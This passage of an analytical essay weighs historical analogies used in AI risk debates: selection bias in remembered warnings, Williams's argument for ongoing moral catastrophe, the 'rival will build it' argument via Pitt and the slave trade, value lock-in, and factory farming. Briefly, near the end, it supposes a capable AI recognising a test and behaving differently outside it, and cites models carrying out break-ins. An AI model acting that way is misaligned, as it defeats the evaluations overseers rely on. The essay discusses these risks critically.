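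Barnett could accept all of Hansen and Tickner's classifications and still hold this view. They asked whether a regulated risk existed at all, whereas he can say that the risk was real but the costs of the rules exceeded their benefits. Nuclear power carries some risk, so it could not count as a false alarm under their definition, however excessive the rules were.

There are also major examples on the other side. In 1898 a British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 despite doctors' warnings of lead poisoning, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Neither Barnett nor his critics have a fair test of "usually", which would need a list of technologies compiled without knowing how they turned out and an agreed way to measure how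 strict the rules should have been.

Excessive rules are also usually easier to correct than extinction. A government can license a nuclear plant that its predecessor refused, though it can't bring back people who died from coal smoke in the meantime. The difference between correctable rules and extinction supports some extra caution about AI even for someone who accepts Barnett's claim about the past, but it doesn't show that any particular restriction would reduce the danger.

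### Why remembered warnings are a poor sample

Both sides of the AI risk debate choose historical cases whose outcomes they already know. This selection problem can make a set of true stories badly misleading.

Suppose that experts gave 1,000 serious warnings over a century and that 50 of them were right. Suppose also that people remember half of the correct warnings, because disasters followed, but only 2% of the mistaken ones, because nothing happened. They will remember 25 correct warnings and 19 mistaken ones, so someone who judges by memory will think a serious warning is more likely than not to be right, when only 5% were. These numbers are invented, and one could just as easily invent some that favour the sceptics, for instance by supposing that people mostly remember the embarrassing mistakes.

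The examples in a collection are often openly chosen by outcome. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with precedents "where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm". This is a reasonable way to show that such failures are possible, but it can't show how often they happen, because the essay leaves out cases in which the pattern appeared and nobody was hurt. A list of absurd technology scares has the opposite problem, since it leaves out the warnings that proved right.

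Successful warnings are especially easy to overlook. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most sprays containing these gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. An international treaty began phasing out the gases in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. This warning may be a better precedent for acting on a forecast than anything Szilárd did, yet it is among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases because critics had dismissed it as a needless scare.

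A single case can mislead even when people remember it accurately. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years as a growing population used them up. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and people still cite the bet as proof that pessimists are wrong. Researchers later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900.

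One remedy is to decide what counts as a case before looking at the results. AI Impacts did something like this when it looked for people who had acted against a severe and complex problem at least a decade in advance. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them on criteria such as how new the threat was and how little feedback was available. None was clearly as far-sighted as Szilárd, who scored 7.24 out of 10. The closest, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant microbes. The scores were rough guesses. The leads came from internet searches, friends and people hoping for a reward, so they were not a random sample either.

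Some cases in the search first seemed to give people little chance to learn from experience but turned out to give them enough to help them prepare, a pattern nobody had selected for. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for example, could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggested that either such feedback is common, and we should expect it with AI too, or AI is unusual in lacking it. The break-ins of 2026 favour the first explanation as far as the faults of present systems are concerned, but they don't show that people would get a second chance with a system capable of taking control.

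Predictions of human extinction have a selection problem. Nobody could look back on a correct one, so anyone alive to check the record will find that every such prediction has failed, whether the danger was large or small. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that the next prediction will fail because all the earlier ones did. Records of smaller disasters are more informative because there are survivors to write them.

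## The argument that every society has had moral blind spots

A moral blind spot is a serious wrong that a society commits without recognising it as wrong. A society may take centuries to notice such a mistake, whereas a forecast such as Ehrlich's can fail within ten years. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our own society probably has at least one blind spot. Some people who want to slow AI down use this argument because they fear that a powerful enough AI could make today's mistakes permanent.

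### What counts as a moral catastrophe

Williams considers wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious, large in scale and the responsibility of many people. Serious harm is closer to death or slavery than to an insult. His rough measure of scale is a million victims a year, about the rate at which the Nazis killed Jews during the Holocaust. He thinks responsibility for slavery also fell on Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced, and on anyone who opposed slavery less actively than they should have.

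Williams writes for moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Someone who believes that each society decides for itself what is right and wrong can reject the argument, since on that view a society cannot be mistaken about its basic values.

Williams also thinks that people can sincerely take part in a catastrophe, and that it matters little whether their mistake is moral or factual. One antisemite might have wanted to kill Jews as a punishment for rejecting Jesus, and another because he believed they were plotting to overthrow civilisation. Williams considers both antisemites about equally guilty. By this standard, AI developers who sincerely but wrongly believed their systems were safe would still have taken part in a catastrophe.

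### The argument from past societies

The Romans were proud that, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still owned slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that anyone can name a past society that avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. Most of these societies thought their values were sound. We are in much the same position, so we probably have blind spots too.

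Our generation could be the first to get everything right, but Williams thinks such a generation would probably have parents who got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

One difficulty is that we judge past societies by our own values, so every generation would find its ancestors wrong even if moral opinion merely drifted, as fashions in clothing do. But drift would not reassure a moral realist, because societies have contradicted one another about slavery, torture and the rights of women, and many of them must therefore have been seriously wrong, whichever was right. We would need a reason to think ours is an exception. We might say that we know more facts than the Romans did and have listened to more of the people our ancestors mistreated. That is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but the Romans could have said something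 similar about their own ancestors.

### The argument from many possible mistakes

Williams then asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have won. He thinks a catastrophe would still be likely, because a society can go wrong in so many ways. It might be mistaken about which beings matter morally, how many people to imprison, when to fight foreign wars, or how much it owes to the poor and to future generations. He even raises the possibility that each half of the human brain has its own mind and that one dominates the other, in which case America would contain 300 million unnoticed slaves.

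Even if each mistake is unlikely, the chance of making at least one may be high. If there are *n* independent candidates and each has a probability *p* of being a catastrophe, then:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Williams uses 15 candidates at 5% each, which gives 54%. With 20 candidates the figure is 64%.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the candidates are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that our society reasons badly about morality in general, in which case each candidate has a 41% chance of being a catastrophe. If our society reasons well, each has a 1% chance. Each candidate still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 26%.

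| How 20 candidates at 5% each are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| Ten pairs of opposite mistakes, such as punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently | 65% |
| Linked by a common cause, as in the example above | 26% |
| All true or all false together | 5% |

Williams points out that many of the possible mistakes exclude each other, which raises the total, but the second row shows that pairing them off makes very little difference. Correlation can make a much larger difference. The expected number of catastrophes is one in every row, so when correlation causes mistakes to come in groups, fewer societies make any. In the example with a common cause, a society that reasons badly makes about eight of the 20 mistakes.

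The 5% is also a guess. If each candidate had a 1% chance of being a catastrophe, 20 independent candidates would give only an 18% chance of at least one. Dividing one worry into several, such as the treatment of pigs and the treatment of chickens, lengthens the list, but these are so closely related that counting them separately would exaggerate the risk. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and some items would have a probability above 5%. His conclusion that a catastrophe is more likely than not is plausible, but the arithmetic can't establish it without better estimates of how the mistakes are related.

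The argument also does not identify which mistake a society is making. With AI, a society might err by building it too recklessly or by delaying cures it would have brought. Williams allows for both kinds of error. He worries that our choices could lead to human extinction, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that a one-year delay in curing old age would lead to more deaths than there are people in Canada.

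### Preparing for an unknown mistake

People often hedge when they are uncertain, as when someone who is unsure whether animals matter stops eating them. Williams thinks people can't hedge against every possible mistake at once. A country that fights fewer wars to avoid unjust killing may abandon people to tyrants, and money spent on one precaution can't be spent on another. People also can't hedge against mistakes they have never thought of.

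Williams recommends preparing in more general ways, first through faster intellectual progress in science as well as ethics. To stop killing dolphins, for example, people might need to learn that killing self-aware beings is wrong, that dolphins are self-aware, and that a different net would spare them. They might then need to persuade fishermen or legislators to act. Technical knowledge without moral wisdom could make matters worse, and Williams asks readers to imagine Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles. Because people fought wars to end slavery and stop the Holocaust, he thinks sacrifices on that scale could be justified here too, including lower living standards and less privacy.

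Williams also wants society to be able to change course quickly. That means saving money for moral emergencies and avoiding laws that are hard to repeal. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery if the states had ratified it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong. He prefers laws with sunset clauses, which expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

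*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), a blog post about Williams's article, objects that both remedies could cause a catastrophe. People may have biases that a freer exchange of ideas would strengthen, and a society that can change quickly could also be quick to follow a fanatic. Rigid constitutions exist partly to prevent this. The Thirteenth Amendment, for example, stops Congress from restoring slavery by ordinary law. Williams's advice therefore works best for policies people are still unsure about, and following it requires someone to decide which policies those are.

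### Three signs of a practice that people will condemn

Williams gives no method for finding the catastrophe. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, a newspaper column from September 2010, suggested three signs that later generations will condemn a practice:

- People have already heard the arguments against it. The case against slavery had been around for centuries.
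- Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity, and rarely offer a moral defence. They might ask, for instance, how anyone could grow cotton without slaves.
- Its supporters avoid facts that would force them to face what they are part of. Appiah calls this "strategic ignorance", and his example is people who ate sugar that slaves had grown without thinking about how it was made.

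The speeches of Wilberforce and Pitt against the slave trade include an example of the third sign. Norris, a witness from Liverpool, had claimed that slave-ship crews perfumed the captives' quarters with frankincense and lime juice and encouraged the captives to sing and dance. Wilberforce answered that the captives lay so close together that surgeons could not walk between them, and that crews forced them to dance by threatening to whip them. He thought Norris's account showed "how interest can draw a film over the eyes".

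The second sign fits slavery less well than Appiah suggests. By the 1830s many of its American defenders were making moral arguments, and in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good". A practice can therefore have energetic moral defenders and still be a catastrophe.

People can also use the signs to support their own causes. In the longer version of the column, The Capital Times' *How the Future Will Judge Our Moral Failings* (2010), Appiah applied them to American prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people and damage to the environment. *What’s headed to history’s dustbin?* (2010), in the Catholic publication Crisis Magazine, complained that he had left out abortion, which "perfectly fits these criteria". Williams's list of possible catastrophes includes both abortion and the pressure on women to continue unplanned pregnancies.

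Appiah himself warned that it can be hard to tell at the time whether a movement resembles abolition, which became common sense, or Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. The two movements shared leaders such as William Lloyd Garrison, who edited a temperance newspaper before he founded *The Liberator*, the best-known abolitionist newspaper.

In 1910, drinking would have fit Appiah's criteria for a practice that later generations will condemn. Campaigners had been describing its harms for about a century, brewers and politicians could defend it by pointing to custom and tax revenue, and many drinkers preferred not to think about beaten wives and hungry children. Yet later generations mostly condemned Prohibition. The campaigners were right that alcohol does great harm, and the World Health Organization attributes about 2.6 million deaths a year to it, but they chose the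 wrong remedy. Later generations could similarly agree that the race to build advanced AI was reckless and still condemn the laws passed to stop it.

### Applying the signs to the AI race

Critics have made the arguments against the race well known. When the 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over twenty years, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. But people have also heard the arguments against vaccines, so this sign rules out very few practices.

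The evidence on the second sign is mixed. Defenders of the race often say that a rival will build advanced AI if they don't, which sounds like an appeal to necessity. But they also offer moral reasons. According to Semafor, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. The hope of curing diseases is another moral reason.

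The third sign, strategic ignorance, does not fit the people building AI well, since many of them describe the danger in public. Deseret News (2026) quoted people who signed the July letter. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta complained that the industry had no credible plan for controlling superintelligence. Strategic ignorance may be more common among customers and investors, who can use or profit from AI without asking what its makers expect to happen.

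Many of the people running the AI race have heard the case against it, and some have made that case themselves, so the race is not much of a blind spot for them. If they are doing wrong, their conduct is closer to what Elmore describes when she accuses people of knowing about a wrong and taking part anyway.

Even a practice that shows all three signs may not be wrong, because the signs are meant to predict what people will condemn. Econlib (2013) points out that future generations might be mistaken, but still recommends imagining their verdict. A Southerner who knew that slavery would one day be unpopular would have lost the comfort of agreeing with his neighbours and might have considered the arguments honestly. With AI, future generations will exist only if the race does not end in extinction, and they may be slow to condemn people for taking a gamble that made their own lives comfortable.

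### "The French will not abolish"

Defenders of the slave trade also argued that their rivals would continue it. By April 1792 most speakers in the House of Commons accepted that the trade should end, but some wanted to wait for other countries. The prime minister, William Pitt, paraphrased their argument as "the French will not abolish".

Pitt replied that if the trade was a crime, Britain should give it up whether or not other countries did. He argued that if every country waited for the others, none would begin. If Britain continued the trade, its rivals could also use that as an excuse, saying that a free country had studied the evidence for years and decided not to stop.

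He also doubted that other countries would replace the British in the trade. France had sent three-quarters of its captives to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where a revolt had broken out. Other countries would need up to £2 million to buy 30,000 to 40,000 people. The House still voted 230 to 85 for gradual abolition, and British ships continued the trade for another fifteen years.

Pitt was too optimistic about Britain's rivals. *The History of the Rise*, an early history of the abolition campaign, records that foreign nations continued the trade after Britain gave it up. His moral reply did not depend on the forecast, because Britain would at least have stopped committing the crime itself. That reply has less force for AI, where a country that drops out may still suffer if a rival loses control of its system. "A rival will build it anyway" can therefore be a real strategic reason to continue,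 though whether it is one in a particular case depends on checkable facts.

One of these is how fast the rival would go. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a podcast interview by Douthat (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call the situation a race because the United States and China have different goals for AI. China's speed also depends partly on American decisions. In testimony to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the "most significant, controllable factor" that could help China catch up. Pitt made a similar point about capital, and his mistake shows that a determined rival may find another supplier.

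It also matters whether joining the race makes the outcome safer. Suppose a careless rival working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a more careful company joins, both hurry, and the chance of catastrophe becomes 15% if the careful company finishes first and 25% if the rival does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is still 20%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who uses the rival as a reason to race needs to believe that joining would lower the overall risk.

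Finally, someone who is racing only because of a rival should be willing to stop if the rival stops, and should be trying to bring that about. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require several leading labs in several countries to stop together, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour an agreement of this kind, modelled on nuclear arms control. As a first step, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended that the US government use its existing talks with China to draft shared guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them.

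Pitt would have been suspicious of such conditions. He told the House that people who wait for a river to run dry before crossing it "shall wait for ever", and he believed that no moral reform had ever begun with all of Europe in agreement. Some critics of the July letter were similarly suspicious, objecting that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Having a rival gives the companies a better reason to continue than it gave the slave traders, but it becomes an excuse if they stop working towards an agreement or oppose workable ways of verifying one.

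### A superintelligence for the Spanish Crown

Effective altruists and AI safety researchers have also encountered a version of Williams's argument that is directly about AI. In this thought experiment, instead of sailing west in 1492, Columbus receives plans from aliens for a superintelligence that would be perfectly faithful to its builders' ethical principles. He asks King Ferdinand and Queen Isabella to fund it, and the question is whether they should agree.

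Most modern readers would not want Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain to have had a superintelligence loyal to their values in 1492. That year they ordered Jews to convert or leave the country. Their Inquisition was already burning people for heresy, and their successors would rule an empire built on conquest and slavery. Such a superintelligence might have made these practices permanent. Philosophers call this *lock-in*, meaning that values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

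If Spain in 1492 was not good enough to receive such a machine, the argument goes, we should build one today only if we have left that kind of cruelty behind. On this view, recent wars, the rise of authoritarian governments and factory farming suggest that we haven't, so we should slow down, ideally by decades.

This thought experiment differs from the usual case for slowing AI because the machine does exactly what its makers want. It therefore gives no evidence that AI will escape control or cause extinction, and a person could find it completely convincing while putting the chance of extinction at zero. It supports the claim that the harm could be very large, and that preventing it is up to the people who would choose the machine's values.

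The story depends partly on what "faithful" means. In 1511 Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican friar on Hispaniola, used the Crown's own religion to condemn the settlers' treatment of the island's people. A superintelligence that reasoned carefully from Christian principles might have agreed with him or with the inquisitors. Even the reformers had blind spots. Bartolomé de las Casas, who spent much of his life defending the native peoples of the Americas, at first proposed bringing in enslaved Africans to replace them, and later regretted it.

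A superintelligence might correct its makers' moral errors if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives this "a decent chance" if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, but notes that how people or an AI would discover them is an open question. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that we could not easily tell whether an AI's values matched the moral facts or only our own biased behaviour. It argues for a process that can revise an AI's values, and even the framework in which people understand them, rather than fixing those values permanently.

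### Whether waiting would help

Delaying advanced AI avoids locking today's values into a machine, but people will still act on those values during the delay. If our society is committing a moral catastrophe now, its victims will go on suffering in that time, when advanced AI might have helped people to recognise the wrong or afford the remedy. A pause also leaves present governments and companies in charge, with whatever faults they have.

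Later values may not be better either. A ten-year delay from 1492 would have ended in 1502, when the Crown was forcing the Muslims of Castile to choose between baptism and exile. A delay of 300 years would have ended in 1792, when Pitt estimated that slave traders were taking 70,000 to 80,000 Africans a year. A delay of 450 years would have ended in 1942, at the height of the Holocaust. It would not have been safe at any of these dates to give a government unlimited power to make its values permanent.

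This makes the thought experiment a poor argument for a delay of any particular length. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors want to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo argues that this would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. A decade might well be enough for important technical work on controlling AI, but there is much less reason to expect it to remove a society's moral blind spots.

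A deeper objection is that the argument assumes we can recognise moral progress. We use our own values to reject those of 1492, and Isabella would probably have thought a society that tolerates heresy worse than hers. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines progress as getting better at pursuing the same moral goal with the same resources, which does not require everyone to converge on one correct morality. This definition fits someone who already believed that all people have rights and then realised that this included enslaved people. But saving souls was one of Isabella's main goals, so a more efficient Inquisition might have counted as progress by her standard. The definition can't settle a dispute with her because saving souls isn't one of our main goals.

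A more practical test, which Williams's sunset clauses also rely on, is whether people who have lived under a rule choose to keep it, since they usually know more about it than those who passed it. Americans repealed Prohibition after almost fourteen years, whereas no country that abolished slavery has had a large popular movement to bring it back. The test is imperfect because people may approve of an arrangement only because they grew up with it. It also works only while people can still try something else, which lock-in would prevent.

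The blog post on Williams's article proposes relying on a few moral principles that seem especially secure, and suggests that reducing suffering is one of them. Reducing suffering is a reasonable guide for a legislature, but it could be disastrous as a permanent instruction to a superintelligence. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a reason to kill everyone painlessly.

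That is a reason to keep even our best principles open to correction, which can conflict with efforts to prevent a loss of control. Someone who fears only that AI will disobey has reason to make it strictly obedient to its makers, and Columbus offered the Crown that kind of obedience. Someone who also fears what the makers want would want later generations to be able to change the AI's instructions, and limits on what any one government or company could do with it in the meantime. Governments could adopt such limits without pausing AI, and a pause without them would only postpone the choice that Ferdinand and Isabella faced.

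## What factory farming is used to show

Factory farming is one of the practices people most often name as a moral blind spot of the present. In Macmillan Learning's *Judging Others and Judging Ourselves*, the psychologist David Myers repeats the columnist Nicholas Kristof's three candidates: factory farming, indifference to suffering in poor countries, and climate change. Myers wonders whether later generations might want to remove his name from something because he ate factory-farmed meat.

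In debates about AI, people use factory farming to argue that the public is less principled than it thinks, that technology can enlarge a harm nobody intended, that powerful beings mistreat weaker ones, that people may come to mistreat AI systems, and that animals deserve the money and attention now going to AI. These arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one does not weaken the others.

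### A test of consistency

Elmore doubted that her fellow effective altruists would have been abolitionists, partly because so many of them eat meat. More generally, the argument is that someone who tolerates a cruel practice today would probably have tolerated slavery, and may be tolerating a reckless race to build AI.

Surveys show a large gap between what people say about farm animals and what they eat. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* (2025) found that between 71% and 85% of American adults considered each of the standard practices it asked about unacceptable. Republicans objected only a little less strongly than Democrats. Yet USDA Economic Research Service's *Animal protein continues to be plentiful for U.S. consumers* (2026) puts the supply of beef, pork, chicken and turkey at 228.8 pounds per consumer in 2026 and forecasts a slight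 rise in 2027. Humane World for Animals' *New poll shows most Americans are willing to make a weekly meat-for-beans* (2026) reports a poll of 2,003 adults, in which 64% of the 1,919 meat eaters were concerned about how their eating meat affected animal welfare.

Some people who call themselves vegetarians eat meat. Faunalytics' *The Aspirational Plate*, a review of 837 sources from 58 countries, found that 3.24% of North Americans claim to be vegetarian but only 0.75% eat no meat. RFD-TV's *Meat Demand Trends Favor Retail Protein Purchases Growth* reports that the share of Americans who identify as meat eaters rose from just over 83% in 2020 to more than 85% in 2025.

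Opposition to factory farming shrinks as the questions become more demanding. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* asked about banning factory farms. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* asked about banning slaughterhouses. Around 40% of Americans had supported such a ban in earlier polls, but Rethink Priorities suspected that many of them were only expressing a dislike of cruelty, so it gave its own respondents an argument on each side and asked them to explain their answers. Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman (2026), in *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?*, asked what people never eat.

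| What American adults told researchers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cages for hens are unacceptable | 85% | Faunalytics |
| The government should ban factory farming | 45% | Social Change Lab |
| The government should ban slaughterhouses | 16% | Rethink Priorities |
| I never eat meat or fish | 5% | Mangels and colleagues |
| Factory farming is one of the country's top three issues | 1% | Social Change Lab |

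One explanation is ignorance. According to Faunalytics' *Global Attitudes Towards Animal Welfare*, people guessed on average that 50–70% of their country's meat came from factory farms, which was too low in 86% of the countries. The Sentience Institute describes a "psychological refuge effect", in which people wrongly assume that the products they buy are humane. Bollard (2023), in *We Love Animals. Why Do We Torture Them?*, blames ignorance and apathy, and suspects that "we mostly just don't want to know". If he is right, the harm is less visible than the consistency argument assumes, though some of the ignorance is deliberate, as it was for Appiah's sugar eaters.

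People can also vote to ban something they buy without contradicting themselves, because a ban applies to everyone, while one shopper's choice changes almost nothing. In 2016, 78% of Massachusetts voters backed a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, although nearly nine in ten American hens lived in cages at the time. This supports Neyman's point that opposing a practice is different from making a personal sacrifice over it. But in 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to end factory farming, so majority support for reform may not extend to abolition.

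EAs do better than the public on Elmore's test. In a 2024 survey of about 2,000 EAs, 25.5% said they were vegan and another 20.3% vegetarian, a combined share roughly nine times the American rate. The most committed members were probably more likely to answer, and some may have exaggerated, but the gap is too large to dismiss. EAs' diets are therefore a poor reason to think they are worse than other people at acting on their beliefs, even if half of them would still fail the test.

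The consistency argument, which concerns "ours to prevent", has a further weakness when applied to AI. Bollard observes that the abuse of farm animals, unlike "rogue AI", will never affect us or our children personally, so people who ignore a harm to chickens may still act against a threat to themselves. The surveys are more useful as a warning to campaigners who cite polls in favour of slowing AI. If support for banning slaughterhouses can fall by more than half when people read both sides, support for an AI pause might also fall once people learn what they would have to give up.

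### Objections to comparing farming with slavery

Defenders of slavery often likened Black people to animals, and many people find it degrading when animal advocates compare the two again, whatever the advocates intend. In 2005 the campaign group PETA toured an exhibition called "Are Animals the New Slaves?", which paired photographs of enslaved and lynched people with pictures of livestock. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, condemned it.

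Advocates answer that they want to raise the status of animals, not lower that of people. Marjorie Spiegel made this defense of the comparison with slavery in *The Dreaded Comparison* (1988), for which the novelist Alice Walker wrote a preface. Some abolitionists took up both causes, including Wilberforce, who helped found Britain's first animal welfare society in 1824. This history shows that someone can make the comparison without contempt for the enslaved, but it doesn't justify using other people's ancestors as an illustration.

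Another objection is that slavery and factory farming are different kinds of wrong. Enslaved people were capable of planning their lives, educating their children and arguing for their own freedom, as Frederick Douglass did after escaping in 1838. Slavery denied them their standing as equals, and would have been wrong even if every owner had been gentle. Hens lack these capacities, so the wrong that factory farms do to them is mostly pain and confinement, and a farm without either might remove most of it.

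The usual reply comes from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk but "Can they suffer?" Bentham's test gives animals a moral claim on us, but not necessarily one equal to a person's. If a farm animal's suffering mattered only a thousandth as much as a person's, the nearly 88 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024 would still count as much as nearly 88 million people. Someone who believes that rights depend on reason, or on belonging to the human species, can reject this calculation.

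The argument about AI depends only on comparing bystanders to factory farming with bystanders to slavery. Bollard quotes Ruth Harrison, whose book *Animal Machines* (1964) exposed factory farming to the British public, as observing that people call it cruelty when one person mistreats an animal but condone it when many do so "in the name of commerce". The same could be said of many people who lived alongside slavery. The comparison requires only that people go along with something they themselves think is wrong, as the surveys suggest many meat eaters do, however a chicken's worth compares with a person's.

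### A harm that nobody planned

In 1923 Cecile Steele, a farmer's wife in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks to replace some of her laying hens, but the hatchery sent 500 by mistake. She kept them, sold the survivors for meat at a good price, and within three years had room for 10,000 birds. Until then Americans had mostly eaten chickens that were a by-product of egg farming.

Several discoveries made it possible to raise such flocks on a vast scale. Chicks kept indoors without sunlight used to develop weak bones, until scientists discovered vitamin D and farmers added it to feed. In the late 1940s, researchers looking for a cheap source of another vitamin found that chicks grew faster when they ate the residue from making an antibiotic. Antibiotics also helped control disease in crowded sheds. Breeders produced heavier birds too. When Canadian scientists raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on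 the same feed, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks.

Each step in the growth of factory farming solved a practical problem, and shoppers liked the cheap meat. Farmers who disliked the new methods had to compete with neighbours who used them. People who worry about AI see the same pattern in the race between AI companies, where each step looks reasonable or unavoidable on its own. The history supports their claim that the harm from AI could be large, because factory farming is an example of an industry doing enormous damage without anyone intending it.

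One thought experiment is to imagine an animal advocate in Britain in 1800 and ask how much of the rise of factory farming they could have foreseen. Steam engines already drive textile mills and grind grain, but there are no railways. Almost all farm animals live on small farms. People are probably eating less meat than their grandparents did, because the growing urban working class lives mainly on bread. Cockfighting and rat-baiting are ordinary entertainment, and Parliament has just rejected an animal welfare bill. The advocate would probably concentrate on blood sports and the treatment of working horses.

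A far-sighted advocate might have correctly predicted that engines would eventually replace horses. But steam power first increased the demand for horses, which worked in the coal mines and carried goods to and from the railways, and their numbers did not begin to fall until the 1910s. The advocate could also have guessed that a larger population with better boats would catch more fish. Nobody could have predicted factory farms in any detail, because they depended on vitamins and antibiotics that no one had imagined. Experiments on animals were so rare that hardly anyone would have expected laboratories to cause suffering on a huge scale.

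Predictions might have been less useful than general preparations, and British reformers did make some preparations. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and banned cockfighting in England and Wales in 1835. Neither law prevented the factory farming of chickens a century later. In the United States, Faunalytics notes, anti-cruelty laws in at least 37 states exempt "commonly accepted" farming practices. If "accepted" means accepted within the industry, a cruel method becomes legal once enough farms adopt it. Lawyers for animals now argue that the phrase should refer to what the public accepts. A law that required AI companies only to follow the industry's usual safety practices could have the same problem, since the companies could all lower their standards together.

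Factory farming is also a selected example, since technology and profit have ended some kinds of animal suffering, as when tractors and cars replaced working animals. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Whales fared differently. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, which seemed likely to reduce whaling, but in the twentieth century whalers with engine-powered ships and explosive harpoons killed almost 2.9 million whales. These cases show that the effects of a technology on the weak are hard to predict, not that they are usually bad.

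Nobody in 1800 warned about factory farms, whereas many people, including some who build AI, have been warning about AI catastrophe for years. The comparison is therefore better evidence that AI will cause harms nobody has thought of than that it will cause the harms people already warn about.

### How a stronger species treats a weaker one

Geoffrey Hinton has used chickens to describe what may happen to people. In a June 2025 interview, he suggested that anyone who wants to know what life is like for a species that is not the most intelligent should "ask a chicken" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). People can control chickens because people are more intelligent, and they use that control for their own purposes. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people, so people might fare as badly as chickens do.

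The comparison explains why the weaker side can't protect itself, but not why the stronger side would want to harm it. People are also more intelligent than dogs, yet Bollard reports that 88% of American pet owners consider their pets family members. People confine chickens because they want cheap meat. A superintelligence would not want to eat people and would probably have little use for their labour. Wild animals that lose their forest to a plantation may be a better model, since they die because someone wants the land, not because anyone is hostile to them.

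A more basic objection is that humans design AI systems, whereas chickens did not design humans. Developers train AI systems on human writing and keep the versions that people find helpful, so an AI's aims may differ less from ours than ours do from a chicken's. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still attack its keeper as an adult. Critics ask why she didn't compare it to raising a golden retriever, since selection can produce friendliness. From 1959, Soviet geneticists bred only the tamest foxes from each generation, and before long they had foxes that wagged their tails and whimpered for human company.

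Those who share Hinton's worry can reply that the fox breeders had an easier task. They could test how tame a fox was by reaching into its cage, and the fox had no idea what the test was for. A capable AI may recognise a test and behave differently outside it. Selecting for usefulness is also different from selecting for kindness, and may bring unwanted traits. Chickens bred for fast growth, for example, often go lame under their own weight.

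Hinton doubts that companies are even trying to select for the right thing. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects the race to build the smartest AI that can do the most things to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". He said that, with the future of humanity in mind, he would instead place many different bets in the hope of developing better beings.

Training on human data is not entirely reassuring either. Most of the people who produced those data ate animals, and many of them said they loved animals. An AI that cared about people as much as the average American cares about hens might sincerely disapprove of harming us and still do it if the benefits were large enough. But the data also contain arguments against cruelty, and developers can choose which attitudes to reinforce.

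The comparison with chickens supports the claim that the harm could be "large", because it shows how badly things can go for those who depend on a more capable species. It doesn't show that the harm is "likely enough", which depends on whether training works. The break-ins of 2026 are mixed evidence on that, since models trained to be useful carried them out, but newer models behaved better in a simulated version of one.

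### AI systems that might suffer

Some people fear that AI systems could be treated the way farmed chickens are. If a future system could suffer, a company could run millions of copies of it, earn money from each, and have a strong incentive not to investigate whether they suffer. Factory farming is a fair warning about this incentive, since concern for animals has done little to restrain a profitable industry.

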